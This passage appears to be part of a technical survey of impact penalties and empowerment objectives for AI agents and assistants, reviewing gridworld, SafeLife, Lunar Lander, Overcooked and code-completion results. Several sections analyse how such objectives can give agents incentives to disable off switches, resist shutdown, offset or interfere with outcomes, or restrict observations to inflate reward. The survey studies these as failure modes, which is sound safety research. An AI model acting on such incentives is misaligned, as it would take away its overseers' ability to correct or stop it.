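where R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The absolute value means that gains count as well as losses. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the agent earns a bonus for being able to do another task after its current one. The new task is to reach a randomly chosen state, and the bonus is larger if the agent could get there quickly. In the full version, an imaginary reference agent does nothing during the first task and then heads for the same state. The real agent gets credit only once both have arrived, so it gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible if it had done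 nothing.

### A box in a corner

Krakovna and colleagues test these measures in small grids, including one where a box blocks the way to a goal. In the layout below, A is the agent, B is the box, G is the goal and # is a wall. The agent can push the box but not pull it, and it can also stay put.

```
# # # # # #
# . A # # #
# . B . . #
# # . . . #
# # # . G #
# # # # # #
```

The shortest route takes five moves and starts by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. A seven-move route goes round to the left of the box and pushes it right.

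A state consists of the agent's position and the box's position. From the start, the agent can reach 60 states. With the box in the corner, it can reach only 10, one for each of the other open cells. If it pushes the box right, it can reach 47, because it can still push the box further right or back to where it was, and from there up or left. It can't restore the starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it.

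The table gives the penalties before weighting, with γ = 1 or very close to it. For AUP, each auxiliary reward assigns every state a random value between 0 and 1. The best of k reachable states is then worth k/(k + 1) on average, as in the examples of POWER.

| Measure | Box in the corner | Box to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability of the start | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 50/60 = 0.83 | 13/60 = 0.22 |
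| AUP | 0.076 | 0.0045 |
| Loss of future-task bonus | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Loss of empowerment (long horizon) | 2.58 bits | 0.35 bits |

The future-task figures match those for relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two create the same incentives in any deterministic world. If the agent loses one point per move, it loses two more points on the detour than on the shortcut. If it also receives the relative reachability penalty once, when it pushes the box, it takes the detour when β is above 3.2. With AUP, λ has to be above 28, because most random rewards still have a good option among ten states. With unreachability, no weight makes the agent take the detour.

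A penalty for losing empowerment would also favour the detour, but empowerment depends only on the number of options, regardless of what they are. If an action replaced the 60 reachable states with 60 different ones, empowerment would stay the same, while relative reachability would register the loss of all 60. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys a vase by putting it on a conveyor belt in place of a dish of sushi.

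### Choosing the baseline

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. Researchers have mainly used three baselines.

Suppose an agent's penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, and a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state where it is intact, so the agent is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. In the 2018 experiments, agents with this baseline did so under both relative reachability and attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

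The **inaction baseline** is instead the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so there is no penalty to avoid. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Relative reachability with γ = 1 avoids offsetting in this case because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty.

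Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized for each effect once, so it gains nothing by undoing the effect later. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. To catch such effects, the agent has to simulate acting now and then waiting, and compare the result with waiting throughout.

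Even with these simulations, the stepwise baseline does too little to discourage side effects. In an example from the future-task paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

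Krakovna and colleagues therefore return to the baseline of inaction from the start and rely on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent at every step while the rescued vase is intact. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that rewards which continue after the task is done give the agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

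Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. The stepwise baseline then doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In chaotic surroundings, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction. Lindner and colleagues warn that a strong penalty would then stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one might not prevent real damage.

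Chance causes a further difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues say there is an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more of the auxiliary reward than the baseline policy does. They prove that the future-task bonus with a reference agent creates no such incentive in a deterministic world. But suppose a person walks into the room and breaks a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the person break it in those cases and leave the vase alone the other 90% of the time. To do that, it would need to know what would have happened on each occasion without its involvement, which is hard to find out outside a simulator.

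### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five small grids. Each grid has one behavior the agent should avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. A tick means the agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
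|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The agents normally used 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough. Much of AUP's advantage over relative reachability seems to come from its baseline and from penalising gains. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with those two changes.

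The penalty has to cover gains in options as well as losses, or it won't apply when an agent disables its off switch. If the agent does nothing, someone switches it off, so disabling the switch leaves it with more options than the baseline. The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for each step the agent is on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1 point before scaling. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch with waiting until someone switches the agent off, the penalty is about 250. A version of AUP without this longer comparison failed the off-switch test.

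In the future-task experiments, an agent with no auxiliary reward caused two side effects per episode in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, and three in a larger version. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start didn't help, because collecting a coin made returning impossible. With the exact future-task bonus, the agent caused no side effects in the smaller puzzle, but the method ran out of memory in the larger one. With a neural-network approximation of the bonus, the agent caused 0.53 side effects per episode in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger one. In the sushi world, the agent using the approximation interfered 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it.

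Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The task reward ignores green patterns, and disturbing them counts as a side effect. The agent used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a network trained to compress the screen into one number. In three tasks, it caused 28%, 63% and 39% of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused. In the third, where new cells appeared at random, it also earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward. In a fourth task, it still caused three quarters of the ordinary agent's side effects.

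A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state prevented more side effects in two of the static tasks, but the agent trained with it usually earned no reward when cells appeared at random. These tests used the same levels as training, so they are weaker evidence of how the agents would behave on new levels.

The weight of the penalty is hard to set. In SafeLife, the AUP agent stopped moving when the weight was too high. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who lowers the weight in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the auxiliary returns with scores from several overseers, and adjusts the weight during use according to how often harm occurs.

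### Whether a state can occur and who decides

Reachability measures whether a state can still occur, while empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine whether it does. Suppose someone replaces a four-position lever with a wheel that spins to one of four positions at random at every step. Each position will still come up eventually, so relative reachability measures no loss with γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, it measures a loss of about 0.02, because the agent may have to wait for the position it wants. One-step empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.

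The difference matters more when the agent's actions affect a person. Suppose a person could walk freely between four rooms, but a robot now wheels them from room to room on its own schedule. The robot can still take the person to any of the rooms, so relative reachability doesn't change. But the person's empowerment over their own location falls from 2 bits to 0. Yang and colleagues argue for measuring a bystander's empowerment directly, because penalties like AUP and relative reachability don't depend on whose actions lead to a state.

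### When the agent holds the only key

Limiting an agent's power doesn't necessarily protect anyone else's. Suppose a robot and a person are in a hall, with seven rooms behind a locked door, and the robot has the only key. Whoever has the key locks the door behind them. Each has 3 bits of empowerment over their own location if they can get through the door and 0 if they can't.

| What the robot does | Robot's empowerment | Person's empowerment |
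|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Gives the person the key | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Unlocks the door for good | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Destroys the key | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A penalty for any change in the robot's own options discourages it from giving the key away, because it loses 3 bits by doing so and none by keeping the key. A penalty for gains alone has no effect here, because the robot already has all the options. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to minimise the agent's empowerment, on the theory that an agent with less control causes smaller side effects. They reject it because empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. In this example, minimising empowerment would also make destroying the key as good as giving it to the person.

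A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would hand over the key or unlock the door. In a similar gridworld in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot rewarded according to a measure of human power fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five runs.

The person's power can also serve as a constraint. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggest requiring that human power never fall below its starting level while the robot pursues some other aim, although they warn that this may sometimes be impossible. If the robot has the key at the start, the constraint lets it keep the key, because the person has no power to lose. If the key is on the floor, where the person could pick it up, the constraint forbids the robot from pocketing it. With γ = 1, a penalty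 on the robot's own options would let the robot pocket the key, because it could have picked up the key at any time and can still put it back.

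## Assisting people by maximising their empowerment

In most research on assistive agents, the assistant tries to work out what a person wants and then helps them get it. It starts with a set of possible goals, raises the probability of those that fit the person's actions, and acts on the most likely one. A rival proposal is for the assistant to raise the person's empowerment without inferring their goal, so that they can more easily reach whatever they want.

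### When goal inference fails

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give two reasons why an assistant might infer the wrong goal. Its model of how people choose may be wrong, or the person's real goal may not be in the set it considers. In their illustration, a robot controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers B and opens only that door. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open B and C. It would have no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. If the person can also stay where they are, opening B alone gives them log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, while opening B and C gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the same as opening all four doors.

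Du and colleagues also want to protect people's autonomy. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person past them or clear a path. The person gets to the other end either way, but with a clear path they walk there themselves and can change their mind.

### The objective

Let h be the person's action, r the assistant's action, and π_R(r | s, h) the chance that the assistant responds to h with r in state s. The channel from the person's action to the next state is then

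p(s′ | s, h) = Σ π_R(r | s, h) p(s′ | s, h, r)

where the sum runs over the assistant's possible actions. The person's empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E_H(s; π_R) = max over p(h) of I(H; S′ | s)

Over a longer horizon, as in the single-agent case, the assistant looks for the policy π_R that maximises the discounted sum of E_H. The maximum inside E_H is over all the actions the person could take, but the assistant controls only its own actions.

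An assistant can raise E_H by improving the state of the world, such as by clearing the hallway. It can also raise E_H by changing how it responds to the person, because its policy is part of the channel. Suppose a person in bed can make eight gestures but can't reach any of eight objects across the room. If a robot ignores the gestures, the person has 0 bits of empowerment over which object arrives. If the robot fetches a different object for each gesture, they have 3 bits. If it fetches the right object only half the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random, they have 0.60 bits. If it always correctly guessed what the person wanted and brought it unprompted, they would still have 0 bits, despite getting what they wanted.

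### A replacement for the Three Laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, used this objective as one part of a general guide for robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. A robot can only follow such laws if it understands words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani replace each law with a channel capacity:

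| Quantity | Channel | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person's actions to person's sensors | Protection |
| Transfer empowerment | Person's actions to robot's sensors | Responsiveness |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors | Self-preservation |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises that empowerment will shield them. The incentive appears only when the person is close enough to the beam to walk past it within the horizon. The robot also has a reason not to stand right beside the person, where it would get in their way.

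In another simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever it comes too close to the person. The robot's own empowerment is zero inside that distance, so a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would stay away from people. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring at the shutdown distance, because a person there can decide whether the robot keeps running by stepping towards it or away. The robot's own empowerment starts to drop in the same ring. Salge and Polani conclude that only one agent at a time can have full control over a shared variable.

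Transfer empowerment also rises when the robot reacts reliably. If the robot mirrors the person's movements whenever it can see them, the person can influence it from anywhere in its line of sight. As with the gestures, it doesn't matter which response goes with which movement. The person could learn the pattern and use it as a simple command language.

The three quantities can conflict, and Salge and Polani have no settled way to combine them. If human empowerment always came first, the other two would almost never count, because nearly every choice changes human empowerment at least slightly. A weighted sum avoids this, but someone has to choose the weights. In a dungeon game by Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues, a computer-controlled companion used such a sum. When enemies threatened both it and the player, it saved itself first, then rescued the player, who had more health and could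 survive a hit. That order goes against the ranking of the Three Laws but may have been better for the player, who suffered a minor injury but kept a companion.

Salge and Polani suggest that the conflict might disappear over a long enough horizon. A robot that maximised only the person's future empowerment would try to stay in working order and responsive so that it could go on helping. They did not test this conjecture in their simulations. If it is right, the robot would have an incentive to avoid shutdown even with its own empowerment left out of the objective. Suppose a person can reach eight outcomes with the robot's help and two without it. Switching the robot off then reduces their empowerment by 2 bits per step, or 20 bits in total with γ = 0.9. An off switch gives the person another option, so the robot would have a reason to let them keep the switch but also to stop them from using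 it.

Empowerment is difficult in practice to calculate over a long horizon. A robot with a short horizon might stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would also oppose any restriction whose benefits come later, such as an environmental law. Salge and Polani therefore think the method is best suited to preventing obstruction and harm with immediate consequences. Even then, the robot has to recognise the person and model what they can do and perceive.

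### Tests with blocks and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference and then tried an approximation of it with real users. The assistant's reward is

R + c × E_H

where R covers anything unrelated to the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of empowerment.

In the first experiment, a simulated person on a grid walks greedily towards a goal, but heavy blocks trap them. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know where the goal is. It estimates the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences and taking the logarithm of the number of different final states. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

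| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the real goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two wrong candidates | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Spread of final states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
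| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference did better than empowerment when the set of candidate goals was small and correct. It succeeded every time, and in the centre the person needed about half as many steps. With a wrong or very large set, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck until time ran out. An assistant could escape by switching to empowerment when this happens, and Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods. The experiment suits empowerment because a trapped person needs a way out whatever their goal is. It is weaker evidence about helping people who can already move freely and need something specific.

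The "spread of final states" in the table is a substitute for empowerment that takes less computation. The assistant simulates a few random futures and calculates the variance of the final states. Counting distinct states is meaningless when states are continuous, and existing estimators were too slow to train an assistant alongside a live user. But variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, not on how many there are. Someone who can end up only at −10 or +10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment, and the variance is 100 if both ends are equally likely. Someone who can reach all 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10 has 4.39 bits, but the variance is only 36.7 if all are equally likely. Variance also includes any spread due to chance, so Du and colleagues assume that noise is small and equal everywhere.

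They used the substitute in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An automated copilot could change the player's commands. It received a reward for landing in the right place but couldn't see the flags, so it had to rely on the player's last 20 commands. One version of the copilot also received a small bonus for the variance of the lander's position over ten random futures. The experiment therefore compared a task reward with and without the bonus, rather than empowerment with a task reward.

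With simulated pilots, the bonus helped most when the pilot chose a wrong action 30% of the time. This pilot landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts when flying alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that had the bonus. A pilot who tended to repeat the previous action did about equally well with either copilot (38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it).

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in an order that varied between participants. The average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the bonus (p < 0.0001). Participants also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their control over the lander higher with it too (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the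 number of questions.

The copilot helped mainly by slowing and steadying the lander. Some participants said that this reduced their control over the sideways thrusters. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which prevented landing. A hovering lander has many more possible futures than a landed one. The variance also doesn't show whether the pilot or the copilot determines which future occurs.

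### Counting another agent's choices

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) train a helper to give another agent more choices. They measure choice in three ways: the number of states the other agent can reach within a given number of steps, the entropy of its state after that many steps, and the entropy of its next action.

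In a deterministic world, the logarithm of the first measure equals empowerment. The second measure itself equals empowerment if the other agent reaches every possible state equally often. In a noisy world, both measures also include chance outcomes, so a helper could increase them by making the surroundings more random. The third measure is quick to compute but, like effective empowerment, it is low for someone who walks straight to a known destination.

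Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers in three multi-agent environments and report that the helpers performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. But in one grid experiment, the helper blocked the way into a dead end. A dead end offers few choices, so this reward gives the helper a reason to keep others out, even if what they want is inside. Du and colleagues' copilot prevented landings for much the same reason.

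### Learning the influence a person actually has

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers and colleagues, replaces the person's empowerment with their effective empowerment. The assistant maximises

E[Σ γᵗ I(H_t ; S⁺ | s_t)]

where H_t is the person's action at step t, and S⁺ is a future state that lies k steps further on with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. The assistant doesn't have to work out what the person could achieve by acting in ways they never do, and it gives more weight to outcomes they actually pursue. The sum over time lets it accept a temporary loss of influence for a larger gain later. In their gridworld, an assistant that considered only the present step did much worse.

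The method learns three representations, each a list of numbers. One summarises the present state and both agents' actions, another leaves out the person's action, and the third summarises a future state. Training with InfoNCE makes the first two match the future states that really followed. The assistant's reward is the first match minus the second:

(φ(s, r, h) − φ′(s, r)) · ψ(s⁺)

After perfect training, this equals the logarithm of how much more likely s⁺ becomes once the person's action is known, plus a constant. Its average is the mutual information plus the same constant. The assistant has to observe the person's actions but doesn't need a model of their goals.

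#### A theorem about reward

Myers and colleagues also present a theorem that links this objective to what people want. It assumes that a person picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the discounted reward they can expect after that action and β measures how reliably they choose better actions. Let J be the person's expected reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over many possible reward functions. For a long enough horizon (γ close to 1), the theorem states that

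√E ≤ (β/e) J

where E is effective empowerment in nats. Equivalently, J is at least (e/β)√E. If β = 5 and E = 0.5, the average reward is at least 0.38.

The theorem also assumes that the possible reward functions are spread evenly, so that the person is equally likely to value any state, and that every state is reachable from the starting state. A world with irreversible choices can violate the second assumption.

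Even if the theorem holds, it gives a minimum but doesn't rank policies. With β = 5, one policy might have E = 0.5 and J = 0.9, and another E = 0.6 and J = 0.5. Both satisfy the inequality, but an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would choose the second. The result is also an average over goals, so it doesn't guarantee anything to a person with one particular goal.

In the long-horizon limit, effective empowerment reflects how much people's actions reveal about their goals, rather than what those actions cause. In the proof, a single action eventually stops affecting where the person ends up, because every state remains reachable. The action still carries information about the distant future, but only because the person's goal influences both.

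One step of the proof also appears faulty. A lemma shows that if the values of the actions lie between 0 and 1, the person's choice has at most (β/e)² nats less entropy than a random choice. The proof then multiplies this limit by the square of the person's average reward, which the lemma doesn't justify. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and β = 1. The person picks the better action 73.1% of the time, and the entropy of their choice is 0.111 nats below that of a coin toss. This difference is within the lemma's limit of 0.135 nats but exceeds the proof's smaller limit of 0.072. The argument therefore doesn't establish the theorem, though the theorem might still be true under its own assumptions.

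#### Results with simulated people

Myers and colleagues first repeated Du and colleagues' block experiment. With two blocks, both methods eventually did about equally well, although the new one learned more slowly. In harder versions with up to ten blocks, the new method earned much more reward, while the older one did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's part. The scores are the rewards earned:

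| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens. In the cramped room, however, even the random assistant clearly beat reward inference, so the alternatives were weak there and the improvement over random help is a better measure of the method's value. In one episode, the assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner, but following the person's lead gave their action more effect.

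None of these experiments involved real people, and the assistant's trial-and-error learning could be slow or risky with them. Myers and colleagues also assume that both agents observe the same state. They warn that an assistant that can restrict what it observes might do so to raise its reward without helping.

### Completing only the predictable text

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often propose a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues train the assistant to stop before the first real decision.

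Their method, Empower, needs only finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how likely each continuation is, given the text so far. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The method keeps the longest stretch of the real continuation that satisfies

−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

where η is a threshold. This is the same as requiring the whole stretch to have a probability above 2^(−η). The assistant then learns to produce that stretch and stop.

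Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, each given the ones before. Their cumulative probability is 0.99 after one token, 0.97 after two, 0.92 after three and 0.55 after four. With η = 0.32, the minimum is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. With η = 4, the minimum is 0.0625, so it would write all four.

An assistant can empower a programmer by writing the text over which the programmer has the least influence. This text is predictable, so each token carries little information and typing it is a poor use of the programmer's time. Suppose a programmer has to type eight tokens that carry 0.05 bits each and then two that carry 3 bits each. That conveys 6.4 bits in ten actions, an average of 0.64 bits per action. If the assistant fills in the first eight, the programmer conveys 6 bits in two actions,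 an average of 3 bits per action. The range of possible programs is no larger than before, but each of the programmer's actions does more to determine which one gets written.

#### The study with programmers

Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, a game with lava squares or a keyboard with special keys. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained with Empower. The other did not have this training, and its suggestions were limited to 20 tokens.

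| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower therefore made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate (p = 0.0002). The reported p-value for the preference for Empower is 0.015, which matches a one-sided test of 14 choices out of 18. A two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

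The study supports the claim that people like an assistant that interrupts less and makes fewer mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the assistant increased what they could achieve, because it reports preferences, acceptance and deletions, not how many problems people solved or how fast. Unlike the other assistant, Empower had been trained on programming solutions, and its suggestions were shorter. Either difference could explain some of the preference for it.

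#### Simulated programmers

In a larger test, a language model played the programmer and accepted or rejected each suggestion before adding up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues measured how many of 554 competitive programming problems it solved. They compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Solved with Empower | Solved with best alternative |
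|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empowerment did best in all six combinations, but the standard errors are about two percentage points, so the fifth difference may be noise. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but only one combination in the detailed results improved by about that much, from 9.7% to 28.2%. Compared with assistants trained to write 20 tokens, the average improvement is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama.

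Training on the same programs with fixed lengths worked less well, which suggests that choosing where to stop matters. Making suggestions short was not enough either. With Llama as the programmer, the untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had the highest acceptance rates but led to fewer solved problems. The results don't include a programmer working without an assistant, so they show which assistant was best but not how much any of them helped.

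The simulated tests used η = 0.32, which required a stretch of text to have a probability of at least about 80%. The human study used η = 4, which participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer, and this lowered the minimum to about 6%. With a minimum that low, an assistant may well write past a point where the person has a real decision to make.

### How much of channel capacity remains

Ellis and colleagues connect their rule to empowerment through several approximations. They start with effective empowerment instead of the maximum. They also consider only the next token, which leaves out how a suggestion affects the programmer's later choices. Mutual information then gives way to an upper bound:

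I(next token; future text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

The two sides are equal if the token stays in the program, because the future text then shows which token the programmer chose. But then the choice between two variable names counts as much as the choice between two algorithms. If the future state were the program's behaviour instead of its text, the names would contribute nothing, and the entropy could be much higher than the programmer's actual influence.

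The rule also uses −log₂ p for the token that came next instead of the entropy. The two are equal only on average, and only if the language model's probabilities are right. If the model assigns 99% to one token and 1% to another, and the second appears, the rule records 6.64 bits, although the entropy at that point is 0.08 bits.

Another substitution matters more for assistance. The method uses the language model's uncertainty to measure the programmer's freedom to choose, but the model is given only the code and not the problem. If the problem requires the program to print "Game Over", the model may assign those words a low probability even though the programmer has no choice about them. The programs in the training data also don't show how people choose, because a language model generated them.

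Because the threshold applies to the whole stretch, the rule can also stop the assistant where there is no decision to make. If every token has a probability of 0.98, the stretch falls below the 80% minimum at the eleventh token, even though that token is as predictable as the others. With η = 4, the assistant could continue for 137 tokens.

The rule is therefore better described as a way of stopping when a language model becomes unsure than as a measure of channel capacity. The original objective requires comparing how much the programmer could do with and without a suggestion, which the rule never does. This doesn't make the assistant less useful, but it could succeed solely because the model's confidence is well calibrated. To test the theory, an experiment would have to compare this rule with one that estimates the programmer's later influence, in cases where the two would stop at different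 points.

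## Influence over states and the ability to reach goals

Raising a person's empowerment doesn't necessarily help them get what they want. Someone who can choose between two prizes has 1 bit of empowerment. Suppose someone else can choose between two raffles, each of which gives out one of two prizes at random, and all four prizes are different. They also have 1 bit, because you can always tell from the prize which raffle they chose. But they have at most a 50% chance of getting any particular prize.

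Heitzig and Potham propose a measure of power that distinguishes these cases. Their robot uses a list of goals a person might have and a model of how the person would act given each goal. It doesn't infer which goal the person has.

### Goal-attainment capability

A goal g is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. Goal-attainment capability, C(s, g), is the discounted probability that a person in state s would reach g if they pursued it. It is 1 if s already belongs to g, and 0 if everything ends in s without the person having reached g. In all other states,

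C(s, g) = γE[C(s′, g)]

where E averages over the next state s′, given the robot's policy and the modelled behaviour of the people involved. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.90.

This formula is based on six axioms. For example, capability must be zero exactly when the person can't reach the goal, and before the goal is reached, it must depend only on the capabilities that are possible one step later. Heitzig and Potham prove that any such measure has the form F(E[f(C(s′, g))]), where f and F are increasing functions. They choose the simplest option, which leaves C unchanged inside the average and multiplies the result by γ.

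### Individual power

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment in a deterministic world.

The sum, the exponent and the logarithm each follow from axioms. Four axioms imply the sum: power must not depend on how the goals are labelled, it must rise with each capability, goals that are equally attainable in two states must not affect which state ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. Two more imply the exponent: shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, and discounting every capability equally must not change the ranking of states. The logarithm follows from requiring that when a person plays two unconnected games at once, their total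 power is the sum of their power in each.

With ζ = 2, the person choosing between two prizes has 1 bit of individual power. The person choosing between raffles can attain each of four goals with a probability of 1/2, which gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. (These figures leave the starting state out of the list of goals.)

The value of ζ can affect which situation has the higher individual power. Of two earlier examples, POWER is higher for the pair of actions that each work 80% of the time, while empowerment is higher for the choice between a certain outcome and an even gamble. Individual power gives the same ranking as POWER when ζ = 2 (0.356 bits for the pair of actions and 0.322 for the choice) and the same ranking as empowerment when ζ = 3 (0.034 and 0.170).

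Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. With this value, individual power is log₂ k when the person has full control over k outcomes, and −log₂ k when the outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does. This argument is weak because they also require every state to belong to at least one goal, so the person always attains some goal and individual power can't be negative.

### People, time and risk

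A robot may affect many people over a long period. Present aggregate power combines the individual power I_h of each person h:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI_h(s))

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ protects those with the least power more. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate power of 2 bits, but if one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the aggregate is 0.91 bits. If both start with 1 bit and one of them loses it, no gain for the other can make up for the loss.

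Long-term power then combines P over future steps t and over chance:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP(s_t)))^ρ]

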